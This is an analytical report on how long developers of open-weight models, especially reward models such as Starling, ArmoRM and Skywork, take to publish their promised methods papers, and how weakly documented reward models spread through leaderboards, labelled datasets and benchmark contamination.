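For a highly capable general model, there is a strong case for holding back the weights until the safety evidence is ready. When NIST (2026), which houses CAISI, released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, the weights had already been available for 31 days to anyone who wanted help with exploits. Outside testing after release can warn defenders but can't undo the release. The developer should therefore test for dangerous abilities first, including what the model can do after someone has trained its safeguards away, and publish the results no later than the weights. A paper on the training method can come later, because its absence doesn't make the model more dangerous.

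Hardly any of this applies to a small reward model. Most reward models only produce a score, which can't be used to break into a computer network. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier, and a nine-month staged release of a model like Starling would have served no purpose.

The worry about flaws spreading applies to reward models and is in one respect worse for them, because their errors can pass into other people's models and datasets. Early testing also helps less with them, since it reveals little about where the preferences came from.

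Peer review and the time it takes to write may excuse a late paper, but they don't excuse leaving out the one-page minimum record for a reward model, which takes little effort to produce. A developer can reasonably release a small reward model with that page and publish the paper later. The Starling team named GPT-4 on its model card as the source of its labels, though legal caution might tempt some developers to leave out a rival's model that supplied theirs.

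## How often do promised methods papers arrive, and how long do they take?

No published study appears to have measured how often AI developers deliver the methods papers they promise, or how long the papers take. Researchers have studied some related delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which looks at how soon open models reach different kinds of user, compares the dates of announcement and weight release for five well-known models. It recommends recording when each model is announced, when it becomes available through the developer's own service, when its weights are released, and when a particular kind of user can run it, but not when its methods paper appears. Other researchers have timed the release of training code or graded the reports that did appear.

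The only evidence on the papers themselves comes from individual cases. A paper can come out with the weights or several months later, but these cases can't show which is typical.

### How to measure the delay

To measure the rate properly, a researcher would start by listing releases in which the developer explicitly promised a paper, ideally as the releases happen. Developers can edit a model card at any time, so a list compiled two years later will miss promises that developers kept and then removed, and will include too high a share of forgotten ones.

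For each release, the researcher would save a copy of the promise and record when the weights became public, when the first version of the paper did, and when somebody last checked for it. The documentation delay starts when people can first download the model. For Kimi K3, that was 27 July 2026, eleven days after Moonshot AI opened its hosted service. The end date depends on what counts as a paper. DeepSeek-R1's preprint, for example, came out about eight months before the journal article.

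Promises that are still open are the main difficulty. If the researcher leaves them out, every promise in the data will be one that somebody kept. If the researcher counts them as broken, a developer who released a model last month will look as bad as one who has been silent for two years. Medical statisticians have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and the Kaplan-Meier formula is their usual solution:

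S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), with one factor for each day tᵢ ≤ t on which a paper arrives

Here S(t) is the estimated share of promises that developers have still not kept t days after releasing the weights, nᵢ is the number of releases without a paper that the researcher was still following on day tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number of papers that arrived that day. An unkept promise counts in nᵢ only until the researcher's follow-up ends.

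Suppose a researcher tracks eight releases, each with a promised methods paper. Four of the papers arrive, after 15, 30, 90 and 240 days. The other four still haven't arrived when the researcher stops tracking them, at 60, 150, 400 and 500 days.

| Day | Releases still waiting (nᵢ) | Papers arriving (dᵢ) | Factor | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 30 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.75 |
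| 90 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.60 |
| 240 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.40 |

Between day 30 and day 90, the number waiting falls by two because one paper arrived and the researcher stopped following one release at day 60. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is that 60% of promised papers arrive within 240 days. A simple count gives 50%, or four out of eight, because it treats the release with only 60 days of follow-up as a failure. The typical delay differs more, with a median of 60 days among the four papers that arrived and a Kaplan-Meier estimate of 240 days for half of all promised papers to appear.

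Eight releases are far too few for a useful answer. By Greenwood's formula, the standard error at day 240 is 0.20, so the true share of releases still waiting for their papers could be anywhere from almost none to about 80%. With a hundred releases, each followed for at least 240 days, the standard error would be about 0.05.

The method assumes that the releases that drop out would have behaved like the ones that remain. This would be false if developers were becoming slower each year, because the newest releases have the shortest follow-up. If a developer cancels its paper, the researcher should keep that release in the count as permanently waiting, since removing it would imply that the paper might still come.

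### Fifteen releases

The table includes reward models, general models whose papers came later than the weights, and some counterexamples. Most are well-known releases with public dates, so they can't be used to estimate a general rate. Small uploads with forgotten promises are missing, and those are probably the least likely to have a paper. On the other hand, Llama 4 and Gemma 4 are included partly because their gaps attracted attention.

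The report dates for Falcon, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 come from *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026), which lists the technical reports of 41 model entries. Most dates are accurate only to the month. A dash in the last column marks a case included for its dates, whether or not the developer promised anything.

| Release | Weights | First methods paper | Delay | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
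| Starling-RM-7B-alpha (reward model) | November 2023 | By October 2024 | Up to 11 months | Code and paper |
| Starling-RM-34B (reward model) | By October 2024 | Unclear whether the Starling paper counts | Unclear | Code and paper |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | July 2024 | About 3 months | Research paper |
| Reflection 70B | Early September 2024 | Early October 2024 | About 4 weeks | Report "next week" |
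| Skywork-Reward (reward models) | September 2024 | October 2024 | Under 2 months | – |
| Falcon | May 2023 | November 2023 | About 6 months | – |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | October 2023 | About 2 weeks | – |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | May 2025 | About 2 weeks | – |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | None after 5 months | At least 5 months | – |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | July 2026 | At least 90 days | – |
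| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | July 2024 | None | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | January 2025 | A few days at most | – |
| Trinity Large | 27 January 2026 | 27 January 2026 | None | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM (reward models) | After the paper | 3 April 2025 | Paper first | Weights |
| GPT-2, full version | November 2019 | February 2019 | Paper 264 days earlier | – |

A company's size doesn't explain much of the variation. Meta published a report with Llama 3.1 but took about three months over Llama 3's.

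It is also hard to tell whether a developer has kept its promise. Meta promised a paper on Llama 3 once it had finished training the models. It published that paper in July, but the results are for Llama 3.1, so people who downloaded Llama 3 in April got an account of its successor. Matt Shumer promised a report on Reflection 70B, but the post-mortem came from the supplier of the training data.

Unlike most such promises, the one about Reflection had a deadline. Without a date, nobody can say when a paper is late. If a developer writes "by the end of June", people at least know when to ask for it.

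### The Starling papers

The Berkeley team released its work in November 2023, including a chat model trained with the reward model and Nectar, the preference data behind the reward model. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, Nectar has 183,000 prompts with seven responses each. Seven ranked responses make 21 pairs, so Nectar amounts to 3.8 million comparisons.

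Both model cards included the line "stay tuned for our upcoming code and paper". In the chat model's card, *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues added that these would give "more details on the whole process". The Decoder expected them "shortly". On 4 December, Price (2023) listed a "research article" among the resources in *UC Berkeley researchers present Starling 7B LLM*. This apparently meant the team's blog post, which had almost the same title, but a hurried reader could have concluded that the paper was already out.

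In March 2024, *RewardBench*, a paper on a test for reward models, still cited Starling by its blog address. This suggests that no Starling paper existed yet, although researchers sometimes keep citing the version they read first.

The team later released a larger reward model. Zhu, Frick and colleagues, in *Starling-RM-34B*, explain that they started from Yi-34B-Chat, a Chinese chat model, and trained it on the same preference data. They repeated the sentence about the upcoming code and paper word for word. This card does have something the first one lacked, a set of test results for both reward models:

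| Test: how often does the better response get the higher score? | 7B | 34B |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 76.2% | 80.7% |
| Truthfulness | 68.4% | 71.2% |
| Safety | 76.7% | 78.2% |

The larger reward model was soon used to train other models. The card for the next chat model, Nexusflow's *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, names it as the source of the rewards.

A conference paper on Starling did appear. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which came out in October 2024, cites both the blog post and a Starling paper in the proceedings of the first Conference on Language Modeling, held that year. The delay was therefore at most about eleven months, and at least three or four if the RewardBench citation is a good guide. The conference paper has eight authors, three more than the blog post, but the titles are nearly the same, so a program that dated papers by matching titles could easily mistake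 one for the other.

Zhu and colleagues left the line about the upcoming paper on their model cards. It was still on the original reward model's card in April 2025, on the chat model's card in April 2026, when Hugging Face counted 3,976 downloads over the previous month, and on the 34B reward model's card in August 2026, almost two years after the conference. At least one copy of the chat model, which another user compressed and uploaded as *Starling LM 7B alpha 3.0bpw h6 exl2*, has its own "Paper: Coming soon!" line, which the Berkeley team could not correct.

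A survey that relied on the cards would get Starling wrong, because each of the three pages still carries an open promise of a paper, though the team published one in 2024. Researchers have to search for the paper separately. The promise to release code is separate, and publishing the paper doesn't fulfil it.

The eleven-month wait hurt users of the original reward model less than its length may suggest, because they could already learn the source of the preferences from the card and download the preference data. But they had to wait for a full account of the training and for results beyond the ones the team had picked for its announcement.

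### When the code follows the weights

The closest large study is about code. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, compared the histories of 904 language models on Hugging Face with those of the matching GitHub repositories, where developers usually keep their training code. They grouped models that shared a repository, which left 325 families, and noted where each family's activity began.

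Activity began on GitHub in 56% of model families, and on both GitHub and Hugging Face within the same two weeks in 23.1%. In the remaining 20.9%, a pattern Ajibode and colleagues call "HF First", the model appeared on Hugging Face before any activity on GitHub. These families took an average of 22.35 days to reach GitHub. Families that started on GitHub took 15.82 days to reach Hugging Face.

HF First, in which a model appears on Hugging Face before GitHub, is the pattern closest to releasing weights before documentation. Poro-34B, for example, was on Hugging Face for a year before it appeared on GitHub. The developers of VILA1.5-13b uploaded the model first and added their code later in one large batch. Ajibode and colleagues suggest that such developers may want to share the model early without releasing the training code at the same time.

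The 22-day average probably makes developers look more prompt than they are. For popular models with no GitHub link on their cards, the researchers looked for a repository by hand. They found one for 698 models but dropped 462 of these because the repositories lacked essential training resources. This made sense for a study of how developers coordinate two sites, but it meant that a developer who never published any training code had little chance of being included. The 60-day median in the Kaplan-Meier example has a similar limitation, because it covers only the papers that arrived.

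The GitHub dates are not entirely reliable either. Ajibode and colleagues point out that the dates show when a developer created something, which may be long before the developer made it public. Some families that seem to have started on GitHub may therefore have released their weights first. The sample also leaves out models with fewer than 10,000 downloads, so it covers few small projects.

The times varied widely around the average. Families that updated both sites regularly took less than a day to carry activity from one to the other. In two groups whose activity on the two sites never overlapped, the averages were 109 and 127 days.

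Late code may also differ from the code that produced the weights. The developers of AraBERT, an Arabic language model, corrected a training setting on GitHub on 12 March 2020. They didn't upload a new weights file to Hugging Face until 7 July, and Ajibode and colleagues found no indication of whether it included the correction. A methods paper can also describe a later version of the model than the one released.

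### Rates from other sciences

Medical researchers have measured similar promises for decades. American law requires many clinical trials to post their results in a public registry within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that about 41% of the trials due under the law had met the deadline, and about 64% had posted results at all. In a 2018 Cochrane review, Scherer and colleagues combined 425 reports covering some 307,000 conference abstracts and found that about 37% had led to a full paper.

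Trial sponsors have a legal duty to report, but a developer who promises a methods paper on a model card usually doesn't. If only 41% of sponsors report on time when the law requires it, there is little reason to assume that developers routinely keep a voluntary promise. However, some developers have an incentive to publish because they want the academic credit that a paper brings.

Conference abstracts are a closer comparison, because researchers present the main result briefly and may publish the full account later. But few abstracts explicitly promise a paper, as these developers did. Medical researchers also tend to abandon papers with disappointing results. That should be a less common reason for developers to drop a paper, since they normally announce a model because its results look good, although Reflection 70B shows that good results can fail to hold up after the announcement.

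None of these percentages can serve as an estimate for AI, but the medical studies show how to get one. Trial sponsors have to register their trials before the results are known, so researchers have a complete list to check later. Nobody keeps a similar register of promised papers for AI models.

Formal publication is also a slow way to learn about a new AI model, given the pace of releases. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 68.7% of the publications tested models at least a year old. Starling's paper appeared sooner than the median, at eleven months. The median age doesn't measure documentation delay, because researchers may choose to test an old model.

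Some papers are also published without the weights of the models they describe. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) surveyed models for satellite imagery and found that 39% of papers came with no weights.

### What a report contains when it does arrive

The best evidence on whether the reports are worth waiting for comes from an audit that Ul Islam and Zaman completed in October 2026. They graded 41 model entries from 17 families against 24 yes-or-no requirements on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The requirements come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an existing scheme for grading developers' openness. They cover, for example, the data's sources, how the developer filtered it and how much computing power training used.

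| Group | Entries | Mean score out of 24 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 27 | 5.19 | 1–10 |
| Open source or reproducible | 14 | 16.07 | 14–18 |

The gap between the groups comes partly from how they were defined. An entry had to come with substantial training code and data to join the second group, and the same material earned points. The low scores in the first group are more informative. Of its 27 entries, 23 gave the size of the training data, but only five met the requirement on how the developer obtained the data, and none met the requirement on the subjects it covered.

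No entry in either group met the requirement on overlap between training data and tests. Some developers described removing test questions or measured the overlap for certain tests, but the requirement was stricter. Ul Islam and Zaman explain that a zero means the documents were insufficient and doesn't show what the developer did.

They also compared each model with the next one in its family. Across the 24 pairs, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek scored 6 for its first three entries, then 5, 4 and 3. Llama's score fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8. A score can also stay level when individual points change. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from an unusually open American project, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three points and lost three others.

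While a paper is pending, the obvious substitute is the report on the previous model. Developers often keep much of their method from one version to the next, but readers can only guess which parts still apply unless the developer confirms them. Ul Islam and Zaman recommend that developers identify, with each release, which earlier descriptions remain valid and which have changed. A developer could do that in a few lines on the day it uploads the weights, without waiting for the new report.

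The audit doesn't measure documentation delay. Ul Islam and Zaman graded the documents as they stood at the time of assessment, so material that a developer added a year after release counted in full. Developers of older models had more time to add material, which may explain some of the apparent decline. With two exceptions, a model needed an official report to enter the sample, so the audit doesn't show how many models never got one. Ul Islam and Zaman used GPT-5.6 for the first round of grading and then both checked every entry. The second checker worked from the first's records, so they couldn't calculate how often two independent graders would agree.

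Among the general models in the table of releases, reports that took longer were not consistently better or worse. Mistral 7B's paper came out within about two weeks, and the model scored 1. The report on the first Falcon models took about six months, and the models scored 10, partly because of separate documentation of their training data. Llama 3.1's report was available immediately, and the model scored 8. Three cases can't settle whether more time improves a paper, especially since the scores also cover documents other than the report.

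The audit is of limited help for reward models because Ul Islam and Zaman excluded preference data and everything else to do with later training. A paper would earn no points for fully describing who chose between the responses and what instructions they were given.

A report can also describe a method fully without showing that it works. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined the evidence that 40 technical reports on open-weight models gave for the features they presented as new. Developers usually change many things at once, so a higher score for the whole model doesn't show which change was responsible. In a controlled test, they would train the model with and without the new feature and keep everything else the same. Of the 28 reports assessed for this, 11 tested at least one of their claims in a controlled way, including four that tested all of them. The review also scored all 40 reports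 on five items, and found that 24 met none and no report met more than three.

*The novelty exposed* accepts that a report can be useful without such experiments, as long as readers can distinguish claims about the new feature from results for the whole model. A developer choosing a reward model may not need to know which training technique raised its score, but someone who wants to copy the method or find out why the model prefers certain answers also needs the controlled tests.

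## How do reward models with little documentation come to be widely used?

People can start using a reward model without reading a paper about it. They need a reason to pick it, usually its score on a public test, and a few lines of code to run it. The usual route to wide use has five steps:

1. The developers upload the weights to a model hub.
2. The model gets a rank on a leaderboard next to its rivals.
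3. Other people copy the sample code from the model card and run it.
4. Researchers use the model in their papers, as a baseline to beat or as a judge of their results.
5. Dataset builders label preference data with its scores, and other developers train new models on the data.

ArmoRM, which a research group called RLHFlow released in 2024, went through all five steps.

### What the leaderboard measures

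*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes RewardBench, which gave reward models a common test. Each item has a prompt and two responses, and people have verified which response is better. The reward model scores each response separately and gets a point if the better one scores higher.

| Section | Comparisons | What the reward model has to recognise |
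|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | The more thorough and correct answer |
| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer that fits the question, when the other only looks good |
| Safety | 740 | When to refuse, and when refusing is a mistake |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct mathematics and code |
| Prior Sets | About 17,200 | Preferences from older datasets |

The overall score is an average of the five section scores, with Prior Sets at half weight because its labels are noisier. For ArmoRM, the calculation is (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0.

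Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 reward models, and ArmoRM came first among the open ones, 3.3 points ahead of the next. About three quarters of the lead came from the Chat Hard section, where ArmoRM got roughly 50 more of the 456 comparisons right. It was slightly behind on the easier Chat section.

The testers needed only a model's weights and working instructions to produce these numbers, so a model could join the ranking before its developers had written a paper. ArmoRM topped the table of open models by 8 June 2024, ten days before its paper came out. Starling-RM-34B was fifth, apparently also without a paper.

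The leaderboard could even rank models about which the public knew almost nothing. The model card for ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues' *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, has a ranking that includes closed models. A model from the company Cohere is second, with a score of 88.3, and its base model and training method are both listed as "Unknown".

### From the leaderboard to a working judge

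The ArmoRM card has an "easy to use" sample program. A user gives it a conversation, and it applies the chat template, runs the model and returns one number. The user has to let the software run custom code from the repository, because ArmoRM has a non-standard design.

ArmoRM rates each response on 19 qualities, such as truthfulness, safety and code style. A small gating network weights each quality based on the prompt, and the final score is the weighted sum. In the model card's example, someone asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the largest weight goes to code complexity. A user who looked only at the final score would not notice this.

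The card is fairly informative about the training data. Most of the 19 qualities are labelled with the dataset they came from. According to the card, the developers started from another reward model, FsfairX, and adjusted the ratings mainly to reduce a bias towards long answers.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), the ArmoRM paper, describes freezing FsfairX's weights and training a single new layer on top to produce the 19 ratings. Nearly all of ArmoRM's eight billion parameters therefore came from FsfairX. Training the new layer took so little compute that it ran on an ordinary processor.

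The FsfairX team had assembled about 700,000 preference pairs from eight sources. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models wrote about 90% of the responses in that collection, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels. Anyone who used ArmoRM as a stand-in for human judgement was therefore relying partly on the judgements of OpenAI's models.

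### From ArmoRM to Magpie to Skywork

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, developed at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, for making training data without human writers. The researchers give a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continues the text with a question, and the researchers then have it answer that question. They got four million questions and answers from two Llama 3 models this way.

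The first version of the Magpie paper, from June 2024, used FsfairX to measure answer quality, citing an earlier paper that had chosen the same model. Xu and colleagues also said they would "soon" release a preference dataset. They planned to pair each chat model's answer with one from the untuned base model, and mark the chat model's answer as better if FsfairX scored it higher.

The datasets they eventually released, by contrast, could be built without anyone reading the answers. For each question, the chat model wrote five answers and ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected response.

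Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, then used these datasets to train its own reward models. It also used Magpie Ultra, which another group had made by the same method with the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Skywork started with about 378,000 preference pairs from seven datasets and kept 81,973. ArmoRM had labelled 59,539 of those (73%), people had labelled 17%, and GPT-4 had labelled the remaining 10%.

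ArmoRM's scores had already determined the better response in each Magpie pair, and Liu and colleagues used them again to help decide which pairs to keep. They ranked the pairs by the average score of their two responses and kept the top 30% each in mathematics and coding, and the top 10% of everything else.

Skywork published its selected pairs along with its reward models, and other developers trained on them.

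| Date (2024) | Step | Was the relevant paper out? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May | RLHFlow creates ArmoRM's repository | No |
| 29 May | Blog post on ArmoRM | No |
| By 8 June | ArmoRM ranks first among open models on RewardBench | No |
| June | First Magpie paper, using FsfairX | Yes, for FsfairX |
| 18 June | ArmoRM paper | – |
| By 20–22 August | Magpie preference datasets, with ArmoRM's labels | Yes for ArmoRM, no for the datasets |
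| September | Skywork's reward models and selected pairs | No |
| By October | Four research papers adopt Skywork's pairs | No |
| October | Skywork report | – |

The first date comes from the history of RLHFlow's repository *ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1* (2024). The team may have kept the files private for a few days, so the documentation delay was at most 26 days. The August dates come from *alignment_data_pref*, a list of preference datasets by the Hugging Face user anneyouw, and show when the Magpie team last changed the files. The version of the Magpie paper that describes the preference datasets came later.

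Most of these gaps were short, and the most consequential step, labelling the Magpie data, came two months after the ArmoRM paper, so this was not a case of people relying for years on an unexplained model. But a lot can happen in a few weeks, and by the time Skywork published its report, at least four other groups had already built on its data.

### The correction Skywork made by hand

While sorting the Magpie pairs, Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often gave higher scores to answers by Llama 3 8B than to answers by two 70-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. They had expected the larger models to write better answers, so they suspected that ArmoRM was biased, probably because the larger models' answers were unlike those in its training data.

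They subtracted 0.1 from every score in the 8B set and 0.05 from every score in the Llama 3 70B set, and left the Llama 3.1 70B scores unchanged. This put the three sets in the order they wanted, with the newest large model first.

A correction of 0.1 is at least as big as the typical gap between ArmoRM's scores for a good answer and a bad one. *reward-lens* (2026), a study of what happens inside reward models, found that this gap averaged between 0.02 and 0.10, depending on the quality being scored.

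Suppose an 8B pair has scores of 0.17 and 0.13, and a Llama 3.1 70B pair has 0.14 and 0.08. The averages are 0.15 and 0.11, so the 8B pair ranks higher. The correction lowers the 8B pair's average to 0.05, so the 70B pair then ranks higher. With this correction, Skywork kept 29,682 pairs from Llama 3.1 70B, 2,030 from Llama 3 70B and only 42 from the 8B model, although each set had started with about 98,000.

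The correction changed which pairs Skywork kept, but not their labels. It subtracted the same amount from both scores in a pair, so the response that ArmoRM had scored higher still had the higher score. A bias towards smaller models could not have reversed a label, because both responses in a pair came from the same model. However, a bias towards long answers could have reversed labels, and subtracting the same amount from both scores would not correct that.

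ArmoRM may also not have been biased in this way. Each Llama model wrote its own questions, so the scores are for answers to different questions. Xu and colleagues found that some of the 70B model's questions were harder, and a small model can do well on easy ones. ArmoRM's gating network also changes the weights with each prompt, which makes scores for different prompts hard to compare. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to give all three models the same questions and have people judge the answers.

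Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not searched for the best size of correction. They called the method effective in practice, and their larger reward model scored 93.8% on RewardBench after training on the selected pairs, compared with 92.6% after training on all 378,000. That comparison covers all the filtering together, so the correction's own contribution is unknown.

Anyone who downloaded the pairs in September could train on them straight away, but the published explanation of the correction came in October.

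### Early users and their reasons

Clear cases of researchers relying on a reward model before its report came out are hard to find. The best candidates are the four papers that Liu and colleagues list as having adopted Skywork's data. All four must predate the Skywork report, since it cites them. In one of them, Lou, Yan and colleagues introduced a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty.

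Nexusflow likewise used the Starling team's larger reward model to train a chat model while the promised paper was still pending. But the two projects were closely connected, so Nexusflow may have known much more about the model than the public did.

SimPO is a training method from Princeton that teaches a language model directly from preference pairs. Some of its best-known models learned from pairs labelled by ArmoRM, but SimPO is not a third example because those models appeared after the ArmoRM paper, which came out on 18 June 2024. In princeton-nlp's *SimPO*, a collection of the team's models, the earliest ones trained on ArmoRM-labelled pairs date from 7 July. The history of princeton-nlp's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO* begins on 16 July.

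ArmoRM's judgements also spread through the Princeton datasets released with SimPO. The Magpie team trained its chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Magpie-Align, on one of these datasets, according to the model card.

Even after the ArmoRM paper was available, users tended to cite performance as their reason for choosing the model. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) describes a system that removes private details from text by trying many rewrites and keeping the ones ArmoRM scores highly. The researchers chose ArmoRM for its "strong empirical performance" and because they could control its separate objectives. They describe it as learning from "human feedback" and don't mention that GPT-4 generated many of the ratings it learned from.

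Sometimes an experiment uses the same reward model for both training and evaluation. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) used ArmoRM to create the preferences for training a small Llama model and then to grade the trained model on 128 test prompts. To make the test harder, the grading covered five of the qualities ArmoRM scores, including three not used in training.

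This shows that the method can work when the objective changes, which was what the experiment was meant to test. It is weaker evidence that people would prefer the results. One layer on top of the same frozen model produces all 19 ratings, so if that model represents an answer incorrectly, the three new ratings may be wrong too.

### What download counts can show

Skywork reported about 750,000 downloads of its first generation of reward models and data when it announced the second generation in 2025. That total is cumulative, so it doesn't show how many people were still using them.

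Monthly counts are better for that, although they are just as hard to compare with one another:

| Model | Downloads in a month | When |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 16,500 | July 2024 |
| ArmoRM | 13,500 | December 2024 |
| Starling's chat model | 3,976 | April 2026 |
| FsfairX | 2,110 | 2026 |
| Lou and colleagues' reward model | 62,006 | 2026 |

The ArmoRM counts, from the RLHFlow collection on Hugging Face, suggest that interest in the model held up well during the second half of 2024. The FsfairX count comes from its developers' page for the model. The last count, from Hugging Face, is about 30 times the FsfairX count and is for a model whose developers had adopted Skywork's data.

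A download count is the number of requests for a model's files. Someone training a language model, someone running a benchmark and an automated job that fetches a fresh copy every night all add to it in the same way, and one badly configured cluster could account for ten thousand downloads.

The download count can also greatly understate a model's influence. Xu and colleagues made two preference datasets, each with 100,000 questions and five answers per question, and used ArmoRM to score all million answers. They could have done this after downloading the model once. Skywork then used the resulting labels without having to run ArmoRM.

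Datasets have the same problem. In a late 2024 capture of the user anneyouw's list on Hugging Face, the Llama 3.1 70B version of Magpie's preference data had only 187 downloads and four likes. That dataset supplied 36% of the pairs Skywork used to train the top reward model on RewardBench.

Links between models are more informative. Hugging Face's page for *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* lists 29 models and 11 datasets that cite the paper. Some may cite it only for comparison, and the list leaves out work by developers who used ArmoRM's labels without knowing it.

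### Is measured performance enough?

Many researchers would say that they choose a reward model because it works, and that a paper wouldn't change their minds. Models trained with ArmoRM's labels give them good evidence. Xu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on Magpie questions and answers, then on the ArmoRM-labelled pairs. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from about 25% to 50%. Skywork's reward models, which learned mostly from ArmoRM's labels, beat ArmoRM on RewardBench.

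The paper also didn't help anyone avoid the odd scores. Liu and colleagues found them by looking at the data, months after the paper came out.

But the tests didn't reveal the problem either. RewardBench measures whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers to the same question. Skywork needed to compare scores across different questions and different models, and ArmoRM's first place didn't show how well it would do that. Xu and colleagues' win rate is also limited, because the judge was a GPT model. A reward model that had learned from GPT-4's ratings could train another model to give answers that appeal more to that judge than to people.

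A high rank on one test also doesn't guarantee a high rank on others. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and newer tests. They found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the other tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. ArmoRM scored 90.4% on RewardBench, while Skywork's new model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 85.2%. On the six other tests, the Skywork model averaged 68.6% and ArmoRM 63.5%. Skywork was promoting its own models, but it was also questioning the benchmark on which its earlier models had ranked first.

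The company already had doubts in 2024. After releasing its first reward models, it filtered the data further and produced versions that scored 96.8% on RewardBench. It decided not to release them yet because it couldn't tell whether they were better at judging answers or just better at RewardBench.

Performance figures are least useful to a researcher who wants a second reward model to check the first. In 2025, Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built, directly or indirectly, on the same base model or had very similar training data. A researcher who trained a chat model with one of them and checked the result with another might wrongly assume that the two were independent. *reward-lens*, for example, uses ArmoRM and a Skywork model as its two test cases. They have different designs and their scores look nothing alike, but most of the labels used to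 train the Skywork model came from ArmoRM.

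## What has gone wrong when reward models were used before their training data were understood?

Skywork's 2024 reward models are the best-documented case. Skywork AI released them with their preference data in September, and by October they ranked first and seventh on RewardBench. The training data then turned out to share questions with the test. Skywork had corrected the data and retrained both models by the time it published its report on 24 October, but other researchers had already adopted the original data.

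### Finding the overlap

Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's makers, described the overlap on GitHub in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* and called it unintentional. Most of it came from Magpie Ultra, one of the datasets Skywork had combined. He would never have expected it there because a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, had written the questions.

Lambert's best guess was that Meta had trained Llama on some of the same questions that appear in RewardBench, and that Llama reproduced them when asked to write new ones. RewardBench took some of its questions from an older test, LLMBar, which had taken some of its own from popular training sets. If Lambert is right, even perfect documentation from Skywork would not have explained the overlap, because only Meta knows what Llama was trained on. Searching Skywork's data could still reveal the overlap.

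Lambert's script looks for runs of 7 to 13 words that a test question shares with a training question. It ignores capitals, punctuation and one-letter words. Here is an invented example:

- **Test question:** "Write a Python function that returns the largest number in a list."
- **Training question A:** "Write a Python function that returns the largest word in a sentence."
- **Training question B:** "I need code to find the maximum of several values."

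The test question and A share the seven-word run "write python function that returns the largest", so the script reports a match even though the tasks are different. B is the test question reworded, and the script misses it.

Longer matches are less likely to be coincidences. The script counts the shared runs of every length from 7 to 13 words, so a shared passage of L words scores 7L − 63 if L is at least 13. The highest-scoring match, a prompt about a guessing game, scored 2,128. That corresponds to 313 consecutive words, far too many for a coincidence.

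### Why one count is 4,957 and the other is 673

Liu and colleagues ran the script for Skywork's report and found 5,402 training prompts that matched something in RewardBench. Skywork removed the 4,957 matching pairs that came from Magpie Ultra, about 6% of its data, and left the 445 matches in the other datasets.

Lambert's published list has only 673 rows because the script records only the closest match for each test question in each of Skywork's source datasets. A test question that matches twenty prompts in Magpie Ultra gets one row, plus another if it also matches something in a second dataset.

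| | Original data | Corrected data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts with a match | 5,402 | 445 | 4,957 |
| Test questions with a match, counted once per source | 673 | 460 | 213 |

The correction removed 92% of the matching training prompts but less than a third of the rows. Up to 15% of RewardBench's 2,985 questions therefore still matched something in the corrected data. Many of these matches may be harmless, because 530 of the original 673 rows were for mathematics and coding questions, which are full of stock phrases. Liu and colleagues also thought the remaining matches were probably benign.

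### The retraining experiment

If the overlap had inflated the original scores, they should have fallen when Skywork retrained its models on the corrected data. Instead they rose slightly:

| RewardBench section | 8B, original | 8B, retrained | 27B, original | 27B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
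| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Overall | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Liu and colleagues also tried removing every matching pair, including the last 445, and got almost identical results. They suggested that the removed pairs might have taught preferences that differed from RewardBench's.

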